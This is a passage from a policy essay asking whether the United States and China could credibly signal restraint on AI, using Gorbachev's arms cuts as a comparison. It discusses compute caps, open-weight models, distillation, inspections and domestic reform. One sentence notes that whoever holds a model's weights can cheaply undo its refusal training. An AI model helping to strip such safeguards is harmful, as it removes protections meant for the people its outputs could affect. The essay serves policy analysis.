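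Rivals would have to check the known systems and rule out secret ones, as with a cap on compute. A restricted AI might also help build an unrestricted successor, or make scientific discoveries that the armed forces could turn into weapons on their own.

The mildest proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents where developers set out how their AI should behave. Developers could start soon, and this would at least put the commitment on record. But they cannot yet reliably make models follow a specification, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests.

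Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept escrow or automatic penalties today, and they are not sure that it should. They expect that the more practical measures would not fully reassure a rival convinced that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it.

They reply that no real rival is likely to be so certain. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival puts these chances at 30%, 50% and 80%. The combined chance of disaster is 12%, just above the 10% at which it would attack in the earlier example. If American measures halved only the last figure, the combined chance would fall to 6%, and the rival would wait. In *A Question of Costliness*, Haynes also found in a formal model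 that uncertainty about several things at once can make cooperation possible under more conditions. A rival that expects to catch up would need reassurance only until it does.

The comparison with Gorbachev therefore fails because of growing stakes only in the extreme case. In milder cases, growing stakes make a single gesture less valuable and a lasting limit on the sender's future options more valuable. This is another reason the elimination of the SS-20s is a better model for AI than the test moratorium.

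### A leader with a lead or a follower under strain

The Soviet Union was ahead in tanks and medium-range missiles, so Gorbachev could send an informative signal by cutting them. Its weaker economy also gave him a reason to make the cuts. The United States and China each fit only part of that description.

The United States leads in AI, and its companies own most of the world's AI compute, so Beijing would find it hard to dismiss a large cut in that compute as a gesture. The cut would be even more informative than the Soviet cuts in one respect, because nobody could explain it by a lack of money. But Beijing could still see it as self-protection if it thought the United States feared losing control of the models.

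The US government has also shown no interest in making such a cut. In September, President Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

China is behind, at least in chips, and Dodge and Hochberg are therefore suspicious of its support for arms control. Their suspicion is fair if the proposal is an equal freeze, which a hostile Chinese government might welcome as relief. It is less warranted if the proposal is a limit that would stop China from catching up.

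China is also not under the kind of strain that Gorbachev faced. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites a Stanford University estimate that the gap in overall performance between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed to 2.7%. Test scores can make countries look closer than they are, and China remains far behind in computing power. Still, a government that thinks it is catching up has little reason to seek relief from the competition, and it would give up more by stopping than one that expected to fall further behind.

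China's most informative concession might be to restrict its model releases rather than its compute. JPMorgan analysts, quoted by Qi, concluded that China competes aggressively on the cost, openness and distribution of its models. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. If Beijing required outside tests before releasing these models and blocked the dangerous ones, it would give up some influence in a field where it is strong. Washington would also need evidence that China was not keeping the blocked models for its own armed forces.

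The United States should therefore signal restraint by giving up capacity, and China by accepting limits on its growth or its releases. The Soviet comparison is less useful for predicting what will happen, because the United States has the most to give up and currently sees no need to do so.

### How Chinese analysts read American firms

Gorbachev commanded the forces he cut, but the most advanced American AI belongs to private companies, which can pause or resume development without the government's approval. A foreign rival therefore has to decide whether a company's conduct reveals anything about the state.

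Chinese military writers have treated companies' abilities as evidence of American power. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao studied more than 11,000 Chinese military publications from around the 2016 debut of AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go at a superhuman level. DeepMind, a London laboratory in the same corporate group as Google, developed the program. Xiao used a statistical method to estimate what would have happened without AlphaGo, and found that it caused a significant rise in military publications on AI. The military writers also used DeepMind's abilities to judge those of the United States.

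A cautious Chinese planner could reasonably count every American AI advance while ignoring any pause. A government can buy or seize a company's technology, so an advance by the company may soon strengthen the army. But a company's promise of restraint does not bind the government, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

Gorbachev cut troops without asking NATO to weaken itself, whereas the proposal in Dario Amodei's September essay would have held China back by design. Besides calling for slower AI development, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) noted in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

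Other Chinese commentators pointed to commercial motives. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told Global Times that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". China Daily, another state newspaper, said they also wanted favourable policies at home and continued investor enthusiasm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. It also supported talks between the two governments on AI safety. These articles are good evidence of the official line but weaker evidence of what Chinese officials believe in private.

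Distrust extends beyond state media. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely shared blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Online comments from Chinese technologists mostly supported him. Zhang argues that political analysts in Beijing study American opinion polls and company balance sheets for signs of a coordinated plan against China, and often miss how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs and how much they disagree. Her evidence comes largely from conversations and social media, so it cannot show how common these views are.

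This difference makes the comparison almost inapplicable to a voluntary company pause, because a company cannot commit the state that the rival fears. A law that bound every American developer and the armed forces would avoid most of the problem. The US government would also have to decide what it was offering. According to The Korea Times, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the best chips.

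### Several rivals and downloadable models

The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to scrap their medium-range missiles because other countries had too few to change the balance. That was no longer true by 2019, when the United States left the INF Treaty. US officials cited China's missiles, which the treaty did not cover, as well as Russia's violations.

AI involves more competitors from the start than the Soviet case did. Suppose a state thinks each of its rivals is 80% likely to match its restraint, that their decisions are independent, and that any one of them could exploit its restraint by not matching it. The chance that every rival matches it is 80% with one rival, 51% with three, and 41% with four. In the single-round version of Kydd's game, a benign state needs a chance of at least 50% to cooperate, so four rivals would be too many. The group might therefore fail to reach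 an agreement even if each pair of countries trusts each other fairly well.

The calculation exaggerates the danger from rivals that are far behind, because they could not exploit a short pause. Open-weight models make it harder to know which rivals are far behind. JPMorgan judged that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, both released last summer, were nearly as capable as the best American models. If open models trail by only months, a government or company that could never have trained such a system can soon run one. A developer also cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it.

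Followers may also learn directly from the leader. In September American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies used the technique. If followers depend on distillation, an American halt in releasing new models would slow them too, so the leader would lose less of its lead than the length of the halt suggests.

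Close competition can even make reassurance easier. A country whose rivals are only months behind is less likely to gain a decisive advantage, so those rivals have less to fear from it. The logic of signalling still applies when there are many competitors, but a promise between two governments becomes less useful than limits that cover all the likely competitors, such as controls at the few factories that make advanced chips.

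### Signals that expire

The Soviet Union announced its test moratorium more than four years before Bush changed his mind at Malta. Tanks and missiles remained roughly as useful throughout that time. AI changes too quickly for a government to spend four years deciding what a rival's restraint means.

A fixed cap on training compute limits capabilities less as methods improve, but keeping to it also means forgoing more compute as unrestricted runs grow. If those runs grow fivefold a year, a cap set at today's record would be about a thousandth of the size of an unrestricted run after four years and four months. Keeping to the cap would then be much stronger evidence of restraint than announcing it was. But the rival would have to wait years for that evidence, while its own developers urged it not to wait.

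Haynes found that shorter time horizons can lead states to hedge, which can stop a benign state from signalling its intentions credibly. In AI, a government that expected the balance of power to change within a year might keep racing even if it partly believed its rival's signals of restraint.

Frequent evidence can partly make up for the lack of time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer gives a rival a 20% chance of being benign, and that a benign state is one and a half times as likely as a hostile one to pass each inspection. Four passes in a row would raise the observer's estimate to 56%. That takes four years with annual inspections but one year with quarterly ones. The gain is smaller if a hostile state is waiting for a larger prize, because a state that has decided to pass the first inspection will probably pass the next three.

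Patell and Guest see a similar use for continuing diplomacy, which can give rivals fresh evidence that a government's aims have not changed. Because AI develops quickly, steps that produce new evidence on a schedule are better signals than one-off announcements. The INF Treaty's regular data exchanges and inspections provided such evidence, but AI would require it more often.

### Domestic change in Washington and Beijing

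Gorbachev's foreign concessions coincided with freer speech and contested elections at home, which were hard to fake and risky for him. Neither the United States nor China is going through a comparable change, so a rival has little independent evidence for judging either country's promises about AI.

In the United States, the best corroboration would be laws that made it harder for a president to use AI aggressively. Patell and Guest suggest three changes:

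- Congress could require consultation before any first strike.
- It could tighten the rules that let presidents tell only eight congressional leaders about some covert operations.
- The Pentagon could give up its power to withhold details of the most secret AI weapons programmes from most members of the oversight committees.

The wording of such reforms would matter. One earlier bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An attack by AI systems might meet neither condition. Patell and Guest also warn that such reforms could alarm a rival by suggesting that new weapons were close. In any case, current politics does not favor restrictions on AI. According to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that there could be no moratorium and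 that AI companies could regulate themselves.

American disagreements are at least public, but rivals don't necessarily believe them. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned about AI, many Americans were frightened but Chinese observers were sceptical, according to Zhang. Such a resignation may convince people who know the company but seem staged to those who already distrust it.

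Outsiders can see much less in China. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* describes strict controls on the media, universities and online expression, and a consistent ban on independent organising. A Chinese scientist who discovered a secret military project would have few safe ways to expose it.

Tighter AI regulation in China would be ambiguous evidence of restraint. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that policy moves in cycles between control and growth, depending on how China's leaders see the country's technological and economic position. A strict phase could therefore end when that view changed. Control also serves the Communist Party whatever its aims abroad. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security".

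Giving up some of that control would be more informative. Beijing could let scientists publish accounts of AI accidents without approval, protect employees who spoke to foreign inspectors, or loosen the ties between technology companies and the armed forces. Foreign analysts could also follow China's military journals. Some Chinese military thinkers expected war to become too fast for human decisions, according to an article on Lawfare, an American website about law and national security. A sustained argument against that view in the journals would be a useful sign, though the army could publish one only to impress foreign readers.

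For now, the Soviet comparison fails on domestic change. Either government would have to persuade its rival to believe a promise about AI without the kind of reforms at home that helped Gorbachev.
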